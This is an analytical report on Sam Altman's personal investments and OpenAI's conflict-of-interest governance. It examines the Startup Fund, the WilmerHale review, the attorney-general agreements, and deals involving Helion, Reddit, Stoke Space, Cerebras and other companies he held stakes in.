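OpenAI launched the Startup Fund at the end of 2021, with Microsoft among the investors. In a venture fund, limited partners supply most of the money, and a general partner decides where it goes and usually keeps about 20% of the profits. If a $175 million fund doubled in value, that share would be worth $35 million.

Altman was the general partner of the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI marketed the fund as similar to a corporate venture arm, which normally belongs to the company and invests its money. But Altman raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions, NDTV reported.

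Toner said Altman had kept his ownership from the board "even though he constantly was claiming to be an independent board member", Quartz reported. His claim of independence mattered because OpenAI had said, when it created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary.

OpenAI has always denied that Altman had anything to gain from the fund, and called the structure "a temporary arrangement", according to Quartz. The company said that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to get it running, The Decoder reported. Altman gave a different reason under oath in May 2026. He said he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that anyone else in the role would have faced "adverse tax consequences". He also said he had never received any money from the fund.

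Both reasons could be true, and no public evidence contradicts the denial. If the denial is true, Altman's claim to have no financial interest was accurate with respect to the fund. Even then, neither reason would answer Toner's complaint that he had not disclosed the fund's ownership to the directors.

It is also unclear when the directors found out. *An OA update*, a forum post written as OpenAI's investigation was ending, relays a New York Times report that the board had confronted Altman about the fund. That suggests they knew before they fired him, but the evidence is weak because the post is a second-hand summary.

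The temporary arrangement lasted more than two years. According to an SEC filing of 29 March 2024, control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021. By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets. Altman had kept legal control throughout the crisis, so for a few days in November 2023 a fund bearing OpenAI's name formally belonged to a man OpenAI had just fired. That was a serious weakness in the company's governance, even if he never stood to profit from the fund.

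### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate the firing. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to his firing. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. A slower process might have got them the list of his holdings that they lacked.

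People on both sides can quote the summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm concluded that the old board's announcement had "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. This means the directors did fire Altman because they thought he had not been candid with them, but the firm did not say whether they were right about that.

The lawyers also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of their development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The summary does not mention Altman's personal investments, so a reader cannot tell whether WilmerHale examined them.

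OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the report itself. Taylor told reporters that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman". He did not say what had caused the breakdown, the part that mattered for the question of conflicts. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the episode was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened.

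The new board had an obvious reason to want calm, and Altman had made its appointment a condition of his return. But it also included Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, who had voted to fire Altman four months earlier. After the review, the board declared its full confidence in Altman, and Taylor said the conclusion was unanimous. If WilmerHale had found that Altman was using OpenAI to enrich himself, D'Angelo is unlikely to have ignored it.

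### The March 2024 changes

When the new board took over in November 2023, OpenAI promised to improve its governance so that users, customers, employees, partners and "community members" could trust the company. In March 2024 it announced that it had adopted new corporate governance guidelines, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and added board committees. Altman returned to the board, and three new directors joined. One of them, Fidji Simo, later became a senior executive at the company.

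OpenAI described the change to its conflict rules only as "Strengthening OpenAI's Conflict of Interest Policy", without explaining what had been wrong with the old policy or what the new one required. The announcement named only one of the new committees, Mission & Strategy. Taylor mentioned the audit committee a few months later, in his statement to the Journal.

An audit committee needs information to police conflicts of interest. In a well-run system, an executive gives the company a current list of his holdings, including those of his funds. The legal department checks proposed deals against the list and sends any match to the committee. Directors with no stake in the other company then review the price and the alternatives, decide who should negotiate, and approve, change or refuse the deal.

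Taylor's statement covers the committee's review but not the steps before it. OpenAI has not disclosed how often Altman must update his list, or whether it includes every company in his funds. It is also unclear when the committee gets involved in a deal. Altman's definition of recusal covered the decision to proceed and the final terms, which would be consistent with the committee seeing a deal only once the terms are ready.

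Readers also cannot check Taylor's 2024 assurance that Altman had "consistently followed policies", because they have never seen the policies. The strengthened policy was only about three months old at the time, and Taylor had joined the board after the crisis, so his statement is weak evidence about the years Toner described. Both could be right. If the old policy did not require Altman to declare a fund from which he took no profit, he could have followed it without telling the directors about the fund.

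From its founding, OpenAI stated in its US tax filings that any member of the public could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked for them around the end of 2023, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*. Within a few months, OpenAI had refused to release its old conflict-of-interest rules and announced stronger ones, which it also did not release. Private companies often keep such policies confidential, but few are controlled by a charity that had promised the public access to them.

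### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general to reorganise in October 2025, because both supervise charities. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) devotes half a sentence to conflicts, requiring OpenAI to have "robust corporate governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies". It also requires three committees at the business level, including an Audit & Risk Committee, all made up entirely of independent directors.

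The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes no such rule in its list of commitments. But Delaware's full agreement has a clause matching California's, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the reorganisation.

The California agreement does not define "robust" or require OpenAI to publish the policy. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before certain changes, including a change of control or mission, but it does not have to tell the attorney general about related-party transactions, such as deals with companies its executives partly own. The business needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend its governance guidelines, but the agreement does not extend that requirement to the conflict policy. If the policy is a separate document, the business may be able to rewrite it without that approval.

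OpenAI promised that it "will establish" the Audit & Risk Committee, which suggests that the committee did not yet exist in that form. The committee Taylor described in 2024 presumably belonged to the nonprofit's board, which then oversaw the whole organisation. OpenAI has not explained how the two committees are related or whether the newer one took over reviewing Altman's conflicts.

The agreement also largely lets the board decide which directors are independent. A majority of the business's directors must be neither employees nor managers, and must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board" (the business's own board), could compromise their judgment. Not For Private Gain counted six OpenAI directors, including Altman, with commercial ties to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company,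 Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the board in July 2026, lead Nubank and BNY, banks that buy from OpenAI.

Running one of OpenAI's customers gives a director no reason to want OpenAI to overpay Helion, though it might make him more reluctant to disagree with Altman. By the campaign's count, three of the business's nine directors have no such ties: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Three directors would be enough for an audit committee, but OpenAI has not confirmed who sits on it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard on the agreement. He is not on the business's board, so he would not be on its audit committee.

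Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with the conflict clause "uncertain" in September 2026. It found no public confirmation that the three committees existed, and OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its conflict policy. The company does not appear to have published the policy since. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has revised the policy privately, perhaps after the Journal's article or after Comer asked for every version since 2015.

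The California attorney general is better placed to judge whether the policy is robust. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the San Francisco Superior Court can settle disputes over the agreement. The attorney general's staff could therefore ask to read the policy. It is not publicly known whether they have.

### Did the problem ever go away?

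Jin and Clark's claim that the problem "never went away" could refer to two different problems. They start with how little the 2023 directors knew about Altman's holdings, but the question they describe as persisting is how to tell whether a decision serves OpenAI's interests or Altman's. Even if a board learned everything about his holdings, that question could remain just as hard for everyone else.

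The evidence that the board was uninformed is fairly good for 2023 and poor for the period since. Toner described a specific omission, and the Journal's sources described a general one. Since 2024 Taylor has vouched for Altman's openness twice, the second time under oath, and nobody has publicly identified a holding that Altman hid from the new directors. This does not prove that Altman declared everything, because Taylor, as chairman, can testify only about what he has heard. A better test would be to compare Altman's dated declarations to the board with the list of nine companies that Musk's lawyers showed in court.

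The charge that the directors knew about Altman's interests but had weak safeguards is stronger. OpenAI announced its partnership with Reddit in May 2024, two months after it strengthened the policy. Altman testified that the $200 million deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, GeekWire reported. If the board did ask him to join the talks, as he also said, the directors knowingly accepted his conflict of interest because they thought his knowledge would help OpenAI more than his absence would. They may have been right, but a strict policy would have kept a large Reddit shareholder out of the talks and had him brief someone else. However, OpenAI later turned down Altman's proposal to invest in Helion, so his support alone was not enough to get a deal approved. The safeguards seem to have restricted who could approve a deal more than who could promote or negotiate one.

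The best-supported claim is that outsiders cannot tell how much the new board knows about Altman's holdings. OpenAI has not published the conflict policy, the WilmerHale report, the audit committee's membership or any of its decisions on those holdings. In that sense, Jin and Clark were right that the problem never went away, but their article does not show that the new board is as poorly informed as the old one was.

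OpenAI could end part of the uncertainty by publishing its conflict-of-interest policy, without revealing anything about Altman's finances or its contracts. The policy would show whether an executive may propose, argue for and help negotiate a deal with a company he partly owns, as long as other people approve the final terms.

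## Helion: the fusion company Altman part-owns and OpenAI's dealings with it

Helion Energy, based in Everett, Washington, is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, which no company has yet done commercially. Fusion joins light atoms, whereas existing nuclear plants split heavy ones, and it could produce a great deal of power with much less radioactive waste. Altman owns about a third of Helion and chaired its board until March 2026. OpenAI has signed two agreements about buying Helion's future power and turned down a proposal to invest in the company. Altman has answered questions about Helion under oath, so outsiders know more about his part in these dealings than in most others.

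### How Altman came to own a third of Helion

Helion was founded in 2013. Altman was friends with its founders and recruited it into Y Combinator. He testified that he first invested in 2015, but Jin and Clark wrote that he had been a shareholder since 2014. Either way, he had held a stake for about seven years when he suggested that OpenAI work with the company. He became Helion's chairman in 2015, according to GeekWire.

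The $375 million Altman invested in Helion in 2021 is still his largest personal investment, according to Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026). He invested again in January 2025, when Helion (2025) announced a $425 million round that valued the company at $5.4 billion, including the newly invested cash. At that valuation, the $1.65 billion stake disclosed in Musk's lawsuit is about 31% of Helion, consistent with Altman's testimony that he owned roughly a third.

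The chairmanship gave Altman a conflict of interest that would have remained even if he had sold all his shares. As long as he held both jobs, he was supposed to seek a high price for Helion's power as its chairman and a low one as OpenAI's chief executive.

### The suggestion of 2022 and the agreement of 2024

Helion had not yet announced a large customer when Altman asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with the company. In 2023, Helion announced a contract to supply Microsoft from a 50-megawatt plant and an agreement to develop a 500-megawatt plant for the steelmaker Nucor in the 2030s.

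Shivon Zilis, then an OpenAI director, thought the Helion deal was unlike anything else the board had considered. Robertson and colleagues reported from the courtroom that she testified she had wondered why OpenAI would place a "major bet on a speculative technology", and that the idea gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach.

The Mendocino Voice also reported from her testimony that Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests in Helion to the board and did not vote on the deal. This helps Altman, and her close ties to Musk make it more believable. The old board knew about Altman's stake in Helion, whatever it didn't know about his other holdings. The complaint about Helion is therefore almost entirely that he had too much influence over the deal, rather than that he hid his stake.

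Zilis left the board in 2023, so she was presumably describing the early talks or a first version of the agreement that OpenAI signed in 2024. According to GeekWire, Altman testified that OpenAI had not yet bought any power from Helion and that the 2024 agreement gave it the chance to do so later. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of a later Journal investigation, calls the agreement non-binding, which fits his description. If that is correct, OpenAI risked little money by signing.

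Helion does not seem to have publicized the agreement at first. When it announced the January 2025 funding round, it named Microsoft and Nucor as customers but not OpenAI. It may have privately told investors about OpenAI.

### The request to SoftBank

Jin and Clark reported, citing one unnamed person, that Altman also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to invest in Helion while it was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff, according to Business Today. Helion listed SoftBank Vision Fund 2 as a new investor in January 2025, so the evidence for the deal is stronger than the evidence for Altman's request.

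An investor trying to buy into OpenAI has a reason to please its chief executive. A 1% improvement in SoftBank's terms would be worth $400 million on a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank could then overpay for some Helion shares and still come out ahead, with OpenAI's other owners bearing the cost. There is no public evidence that this happened. SoftBank's fund also invested in Helion again in June 2026, so it may simply consider Helion a good investment.

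OpenAI's recusal rules would probably not have covered Altman's request that SoftBank invest in Helion, because SoftBank was an outside firm and OpenAI's directors had nothing to vote on. The directors did have to consider SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, and it is unclear whether they knew about Altman's request at the time.

### The $500 million proposal

Helion later ran short of money. It had said that Polaris, its seventh prototype, would demonstrate net electricity (producing more than it consumes) as soon as 2024, but the company missed that date. Altman then proposed that OpenAI lead a funding round of about $1 billion and contribute roughly half, valuing Helion at around $35 billion.

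The lead investor in a funding round normally negotiates the price, and the others decide whether to join on the same terms. As lead investor, OpenAI would have helped set the value of its chief executive's largest known holding. It is not clear who came up with the $35 billion figure.

OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work, Business Today reported. If those who stayed out of the Slack channel were among the doubters, decision-makers saw less criticism than there was. Worrying about ending up in court can harm a company's decisions in this way even when nobody has done anything wrong.

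OpenAI declined to invest and has not publicly said why. The doubts about the technology would have been a good reason, and so would the price.

### The second power agreement and the Thrive round

OpenAI would not buy shares in Helion, but it made a second agreement with the company that gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce. Altman was presumably referring to this agreement when he said in court that he was aware of a March 2026 agreement but not familiar with its details.

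Altman left Helion's board that same month, as the two companies discussed a larger deal. He no longer had duties to both the buyer and the seller, but he kept his shares and therefore his financial interest in Helion.

Helion turned to other investors and raised more than the $250 million it had first sought. On 4 June 2026, the company announced that it had raised $465 million at a post-money valuation of $15.5 billion (Helion, 2026). *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that it added another $35 million in September. The total matched the $500 million that Altman had wanted from OpenAI alone.

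Thrive Capital, the venture firm founded by Josh Kushner, led the round. Its involvement raises the same question as SoftBank's, because Thrive is a major investor in OpenAI, has close ties to Altman and has good reason to stay on friendly terms with him. But Lux Capital, Lightspeed Venture Partners, a university endowment and Ford's executive chairman, Bill Ford, also invested, and most of them have no obvious reason to do Altman a favor. Their participation makes it less likely that the $15.5 billion valuation was simply a favor to him.

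### What each valuation was worth to Altman

Altman's possible gain can be estimated from figures disclosed in court. His $1.65 billion stake was 30.6% of Helion, then valued at $5.4 billion. If OpenAI's $500 million investment had raised Helion's value to $35 billion, his stake would have been worth about $10.7 billion. That is a paper gain of roughly $9 billion, or about $18 for each dollar OpenAI invested.

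A funding round also creates new shares, which dilutes, or reduces, everyone else's percentage. If $35 billion was a post-money figure and the round had raised $1 billion, the new investors would have owned 2.9% of Helion, and Altman's share would have fallen to 29.7%, worth about $10.4 billion. The table gives the results with and without dilution.

| | Helion's valuation | Altman's stake, undiluted | Altman's stake, diluted | Paper gain since the end of 2025 |
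|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $5.4 billion | $1.65 billion | – | – |
| Proposed OpenAI round | $35 billion | $10.7 billion | $10.4 billion | $8.7–9.0 billion |
| Thrive round, June 2026 | $15.5 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $2.9–3.1 billion |

These estimates assume that Altman neither bought nor sold shares after the end of 2025. Helion named him as an investor in the previous round but not in the June round, so he probably bought none. The estimates also treat every share as equally valuable, but the newest investors often get extra protections that make their shares worth more than older ones.

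In its later investigation, the Journal valued Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more after the Thrive round, according to Wallstreetcn. That would be about 26% of the company. The Journal may have allowed for shares promised to Helion's employees or just chosen a cautious minimum.

Altman would find it hard to turn such a gain into cash, because a large sale by Helion's best-known backer would probably push the price down. But a higher valuation could let him borrow more against his shares.

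If OpenAI had invested $500 million at a $35 billion valuation, it would have received about 1.4% of Helion. At the price investors paid in June, that stake was worth about $220 million, so OpenAI would have been down roughly $280 million on paper within months. The comparison is a little unfair to the proposal, because OpenAI's refusal may have lowered the price, since investors could wonder why a company so close to Altman had said no. A round led by OpenAI would also have brought in twice as much cash. Still, $35 billion looks like a very high price for a company that had missed its main technical target and was running out of money.

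### How close Helion is to selling electricity

OpenAI's right to buy power is useful only if Helion can produce some, and Helion has become more cautious about when it will. Its first power plant, Orion, is under construction in Malaga, Washington. In 2025, Helion still said Orion would begin supplying Microsoft with electricity by 2028. Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company had since removed that prediction from its website and now promised only "initial operations" in 2028, without explaining what those would be.

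Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, was blunter at a fusion conference that summer, saying that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and that full power would not come before 2029 or 2030. She said the contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether Orion must be supplying electricity by then.

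Helion also lowered its target for Polaris, from producing net electricity to demonstrating electricity from fusion. The new target is much easier to reach. A machine that used 100 units of electricity and got 5 back from fusion would meet it but would be useless as a power plant. Helion said the industry had never defined "net electricity" well and that the term caused confusion, although other fusion companies commonly use it.

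Some physicists doubt that the design can work. Helion's machines run in short pulses. Magnets squeeze a very hot gas until some of its atoms fuse. As the gas expands, it pushes back against the magnetic field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils. To produce more electricity than it uses, the machine has to recover nearly all the energy it puts into each pulse, as well as some from fusion.

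The French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated in a 2026 paper that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he also described himself as a pessimist about every fusion company. Helion also assumes that the fuel's ions, which must be very hot to fuse, can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. The German physicist Karl Lackner found in a separate paper that this probably would not hold in a power plant. The electrons would then draw heat away from the fuel.

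Helion replied on its website that it can recover electricity far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that it can finish each pulse before the ions cool. It also reports progress with Polaris, which it says has exceeded 150 million degrees Celsius and was the first privately funded machine to run on deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. But Helion publishes less of its research than its competitors do, so outside scientists struggle to check its claims.

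In October 2026 the US Commerce Department planned to put $175 million into Helion, partly to develop chips that can handle the large electrical pulses its machines need. *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that the government would get a non-voting stake in return. *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* (Stiffler, 2026) described the award as potential, so it may not have been final. At the June valuation, $175 million would buy about 1% of Helion and dilute Altman's stake only slightly.

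The 50 gigawatts in OpenAI's agreement is a thousand times Orion's planned output. Even if Orion works, to supply all of it by 2035 Helion would have to build that much capacity in roughly the five or six years after the plant reaches full power. The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit that neither company is likely to reach.

### What the agreement may cost OpenAI

Neither company has published the price of the power, how long the agreement lasts, or whether OpenAI must pay a deposit or buy a minimum amount. News reports describe a right to buy rather than a commitment. Such a right would let OpenAI wait to see whether Helion's plants work, compare the price with other suppliers', and decline to buy if it is too high.

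Suppose the agreement lets OpenAI buy power at $50 per megawatt-hour. If the market price in 2033 is $80, OpenAI saves $30 on every megawatt-hour it buys. If the market price is $40, it buys elsewhere and loses nothing. Such an agreement could benefit OpenAI even if Helion has only a small chance of success, and Altman could have gained from it without costing OpenAI anything.

A minimum purchase would change that judgment, especially at a high fixed price. A large deposit would too, because Helion could spend the money on construction and then fail to deliver. An exclusive arrangement could also hurt OpenAI by keeping it from signing with a better supplier. Nobody has reported any of these terms, but the reports are too brief to rule them out.

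### What Altman's recusal covered

Altman told the court that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Before a large supply deal reaches that point, someone suggests the supplier, staff study its technology and finances, and negotiators work out a price. Altman's definition leaves him free to take part in much of this, and he did so by recommending Helion to the board in 2022 and later proposing the $500 million investment.

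The phrase "the decision to proceed" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the decision to sign a contract or the earlier decision to start talks. If it includes starting talks, Altman came close to breaking his own rule when he asked the board to explore working with Helion. He could fairly answer that he only made a suggestion and that the directors decided.

As Helion's chairman, Altman knew more about its progress than anyone else at OpenAI, so the directors had good reason to ask for his recommendation. But relying on it was risky because he stood to gain if they followed it. A careful board would have heard him out and then paid an independent fusion expert to check what he said. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's board did this.

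Altman's authority over the staff is a harder problem. He could step aside from the decision about Helion, but he was still the boss of the people who studied it, and they knew what he wanted. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was not a suitable replacement because he had also invested in Helion. The evaluation would have been more independent if the people doing it had reported directly to directors with no stake in Helion.

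The evidence suggests that Altman kept to his definition, so critics have a better argument against the definition than against his compliance with it. He recused himself from the 2024 agreement "on both sides", which presumably means that he stepped aside at Helion too. If he was as unfamiliar with the details of the March 2026 agreement as he said, he stayed out of that negotiation almost entirely.

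### Two ways to read OpenAI's refusal

OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion is good evidence for Altman's defenders. He proposed a deal that would have made him about $9 billion richer on paper, and the company he runs turned it down. After the Thrive round, his stake was worth nearly $6 billion less than it would have been under his proposal.

It is less clear that a formal safeguard stopped the deal, because Jin and Clark did not report who turned the proposal down. It could have been the audit committee, the full board, or executives who thought the price was too high. If the reason was financial caution, the conflict-of-interest policy may not have mattered much, and it might not stop a proposal that looked better financially.

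Critics can reply that Altman's stake in Helion gained from OpenAI anyway. Business Today reported that Helion cited the 50-gigawatt agreement in talks with potential investors. The funding round that followed nearly tripled Helion's valuation.

Nobody outside those talks can say how much the agreement added to Helion's value. Investors were also excited about AI data centers' demand for electricity, and Helion already had its contract with Microsoft. Helion did not mention OpenAI when it announced the June round. But Altman's stake is so large that if the agreement accounted for just a tenth of the rise in Helion's value, it made him about $290 million richer on paper.

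Both readings can be correct. OpenAI was able to refuse Altman a large sum of money, and it then signed an agreement that probably helped him, perhaps at no cost to itself. A customer whose name makes a supplier more valuable can ask for something in return, such as cheaper power or free shares. If OpenAI got good terms in return for its name, the agreement may have served it as well as it served Altman. If it got nothing, it passed up something valuable, and its own chief executive received the largest share of the benefit.

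## Other deals with companies Altman had invested in

OpenAI has done business with several other companies in which Altman held a stake, and considered buying at least two of them. None of these known deals could have made him as much money as the investment he proposed in Helion. The amount he had at stake ranged from very little to hundreds of millions of dollars, and his part in the talks also varied a great deal.

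In June 2026, Wall Street Journal reporters identified more than 80 companies Altman had invested in and found that at least ten had made deals with OpenAI or were discussing them, according to Wallstreetcn. Wallstreetcn's account, which is hostile to Altman, does not explain how the reporters built their list or what they counted as a discussion. Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that Altman estimated he had invested in more than 400 companies, so the Journal's reporters probably counted only the holdings they could confirm.

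The count may add little to what was already known, since the nine companies on the list that Musk's lawyers showed in court, plus the rocket maker Stoke Space, would make ten. The proportion isn't suspicious in itself either, because Altman invested in many of the industries OpenAI buys from. Finding out whether he promoted his own companies requires looking at each deal separately.

### Reddit

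Altman began investing in Reddit in 2014 and briefly served as its interim chief executive that year. *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners* (Robison, 2024) reported that he was its third-largest shareholder, with 8.7%, shortly before it went public in 2024. Funds he was connected with held some of those shares. The combined stake was more than twice that of Steve Huffman, Reddit's co-founder and chief executive, according to Fortune (2024). On the day Reddit went public, the stake was worth more than $600 million.

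OpenAI and Reddit announced their partnership that May. OpenAI got live access to Reddit's posts for use in ChatGPT and new products, and agreed to become an advertising partner. Reddit could build new features with OpenAI's models. At the foot of the announcement, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and that the partnership "was led by OpenAI's COO", Brad Lightcap, "and approved by its independent Board of Directors".

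Most readers of OpenAI's disclosure would have concluded that Altman had stayed out of the negotiations. Two years later he testified that he had taken part at the board's request, because he had the most context. The two accounts are compatible if Lightcap led the talks and Altman joined them. Even so, the disclosure omitted Altman's involvement, the fact most important to an outsider worried about a conflict of interest. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman of leading the negotiations. If Molo was right, the disclosure was wrong as well as incomplete, but the public evidence doesn't settle who led.

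Altman's position was more awkward because the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, presumably from Reddit over OpenAI's use of its data. In a dispute like that, Reddit's shareholders benefited if OpenAI paid more, and Altman was one of the largest. In court, he cited the board's approval of the final terms and the presence of other people in the room as safeguards. The board's approval was the stronger safeguard, because the people in the room from OpenAI presumably worked for him.

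Altman stood to gain more from the $200 million deal's effect on Reddit's share price than from the revenue. An 8.7% owner's share of $200 million in revenue is about $17 million, before any costs. Fortune (2024) reported that Reddit's shares closed at $56.38 on the day of the announcement and were up 13.7% the next morning. If Altman and his funds already held the 12.2 million shares they were known to have that October, the rise added about $94 million to their value. Part of the rise may have been a rebound, since the shares had fallen 5.5% in regular trading before the news.

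The stake kept rising in value. *Sam Altman's decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion* (Confino, 2024) put the share price at $114 at the end of October 2024, which made the stake worth about $1.4 billion. Confino credited the rally to strong earnings, so not all of the increase should be attributed to OpenAI. Altman had sold his stake by the end of 2025, which ended this conflict of interest, but he kept any gains from the partnership. Those gains can't be calculated without the dates and prices of his sales.

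### Stoke Space

Stoke Space, based south of Seattle, is building a fully reusable rocket called Nova. Altman contacted the company in the summer of 2025, and the talks accelerated that autumn. According to Goel, in *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?*, one proposal was for OpenAI to make a series of investments, possibly worth billions of dollars in total, that would eventually have given it a controlling stake. Part of the idea was to put data centers in orbit, where they could run on solar power.

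When the Journal first reported the talks in December 2025, the known link between Altman and Stoke was that Y Combinator, which he once led, had invested in the company. A more important link emerged in April 2026, when the Journal reported that Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the couple's family office, according to Business Today's summary of the article. The size of the holding is not publicly known.

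A takeover can benefit an insider more directly than a supply contract, because the buyer may pay existing shareholders for their shares. If Hydrazine owned 2% of Stoke and OpenAI bought the whole company for $3 billion, Hydrazine would receive $60 million in cash or OpenAI shares. If OpenAI instead bought newly issued shares, as startup investors usually do, the money would go to Stoke, and Hydrazine would have only a paper gain.

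It is unclear what the board knew. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026) says that some employees and directors were unaware of the Helion and Stoke proposals or uncomfortable with them. This is weak evidence that Altman kept Stoke from the board, because it is a second-hand summary and a director who was uncomfortable with a proposal must have known about it. Chief executives also often sound out a company before they involve their directors. It matters more whether Altman had declared Hydrazine's holding before he approached Stoke, and no public evidence shows whether he had.

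The proposal was ambitious, but other companies have similar plans. Google and the satellite company Planet Labs plan to launch two satellites carrying Google's AI chips in 2027. Investors have become more interested in rocket companies since SpaceX's listing, and there are too few rockets to meet demand, according to Raptor Group's *Former OpenAI exec Kevin Weil is now on the board*. Altman may therefore have had a good business reason for talking to Stoke. But he did not need to choose a rocket company his family partly owned, unless Stoke was clearly the best available.

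The talks ended without a deal, though it is unclear when. The December report described them as inactive. In February 2026 Altman called data centers in space "ridiculous" at a summit in New Delhi, and Business Today reported that the remark surprised some people involved in the negotiations, so the idea may have been under consideration until then. OpenAI apparently bought no shares, so its owners lost only the time its staff had spent.

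### Cerebras

Cerebras makes chips designed to run trained AI models quickly. In December 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with computing power worth more than $10 billion. By April 2026 the deal was worth $20 billion, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026), or about 40 times Cerebras' revenue the year before. OpenAI also lent the company $1 billion. Cerebras, like Helion, was a supplier, and a commitment from OpenAI could transform its prospects.

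Altman first invested in Cerebras in 2017. His 89,373 shares were worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025 and could have been worth about $30 million when trading opened on 14 May 2026, according to Fahrutdinov in *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO*. Newcomer calculated that they were worth $27.6 million by the end of that day. Reports of his stake differ because they value the same shares at different times.

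The lower figure works out at about $36 a share, the price investors paid in a 2025 funding round described in The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. It therefore probably left out any increase that the OpenAI deal caused. The next round was at $89 a share, and the IPO price was $185. The value of Altman's stake rose almost ninefold in less than five months, though investors' general enthusiasm for AI chips must explain some of that.

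Even after the rise, the stake was less than 1% of his estimated fortune. Cerebras had about 187 million shares, judging by the 5.5% stake of its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, which was worth $1.9 billion at the IPO price. Altman owned roughly one in 2,000 of them. If OpenAI had overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion and the total value of its shares had risen by the same amount, he would have gained about $480,000.

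In return for its business, OpenAI also received warrants for more than 33 million Cerebras shares, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s cozy partner Cerebras is on track for a blockbuster IPO*. The warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, would eventually give it 10% or 11% of the company. Axios reported that about a sixth of them came with the loan and that another 17% or so depended on Cerebras keeping an average valuation of $40 billion for a month. Weinberg's *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* says OpenAI's windfall could eventually exceed $5 billion. That would be about 200 times what Altman had gained by the first day's close. Nobody has reported a similar arrangement with Helion, where Altman owned far more.

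Disclosure is a better ground for criticism. Altman praised Cerebras' chips in a promotional video for the IPO, and the company quoted him in its S-1. But his stake was too small to require disclosure there, so a reader could see his endorsement without learning that he would profit from a successful listing. Musk's lawyers also said that OpenAI had once considered buying Cerebras and that Musk had not known about all of the OpenAI executives' personal investments in the company.

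### Software Applications and Merge Labs

In October 2025 OpenAI bought Software Applications, the maker of Sky, an assistant that can see what is on a Mac's screen and carry out tasks in its apps. OpenAI (2025) announced that a fund associated with Altman had held a "passive investment" in the company. OpenAI also said that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, led the purchase, and that the board's independent Transaction and Audit Committees approved it. This is a rare public example of the audit committee ruling on a deal that involved one of Altman's holdings.

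The safeguards seem to have been sound. OpenAI named the people who led the deal, and two committees approved it. The acquired company was also small, having raised $6.5 million from Altman and other investors, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Buys Mac AI Interface Builder Software Applications Incorporated*. But the disclosure left out the price, the size of the fund's stake and whether Altman had suggested the purchase, and OpenAI did not announce how it paid. If it used its own shares, a fund linked to Altman may have become an OpenAI shareholder.

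Merge Labs, the brain-computer interface company that Altman co-founded, raises a different problem because he reportedly owns none of it. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing Merge Labs, it said the two companies would also work together on AI. If Altman has no equity, a generous deal would not make him richer. He had a stake in Neuralink, a rival of Merge Labs, in 2024, so he could lose money if Merge Labs succeeds.

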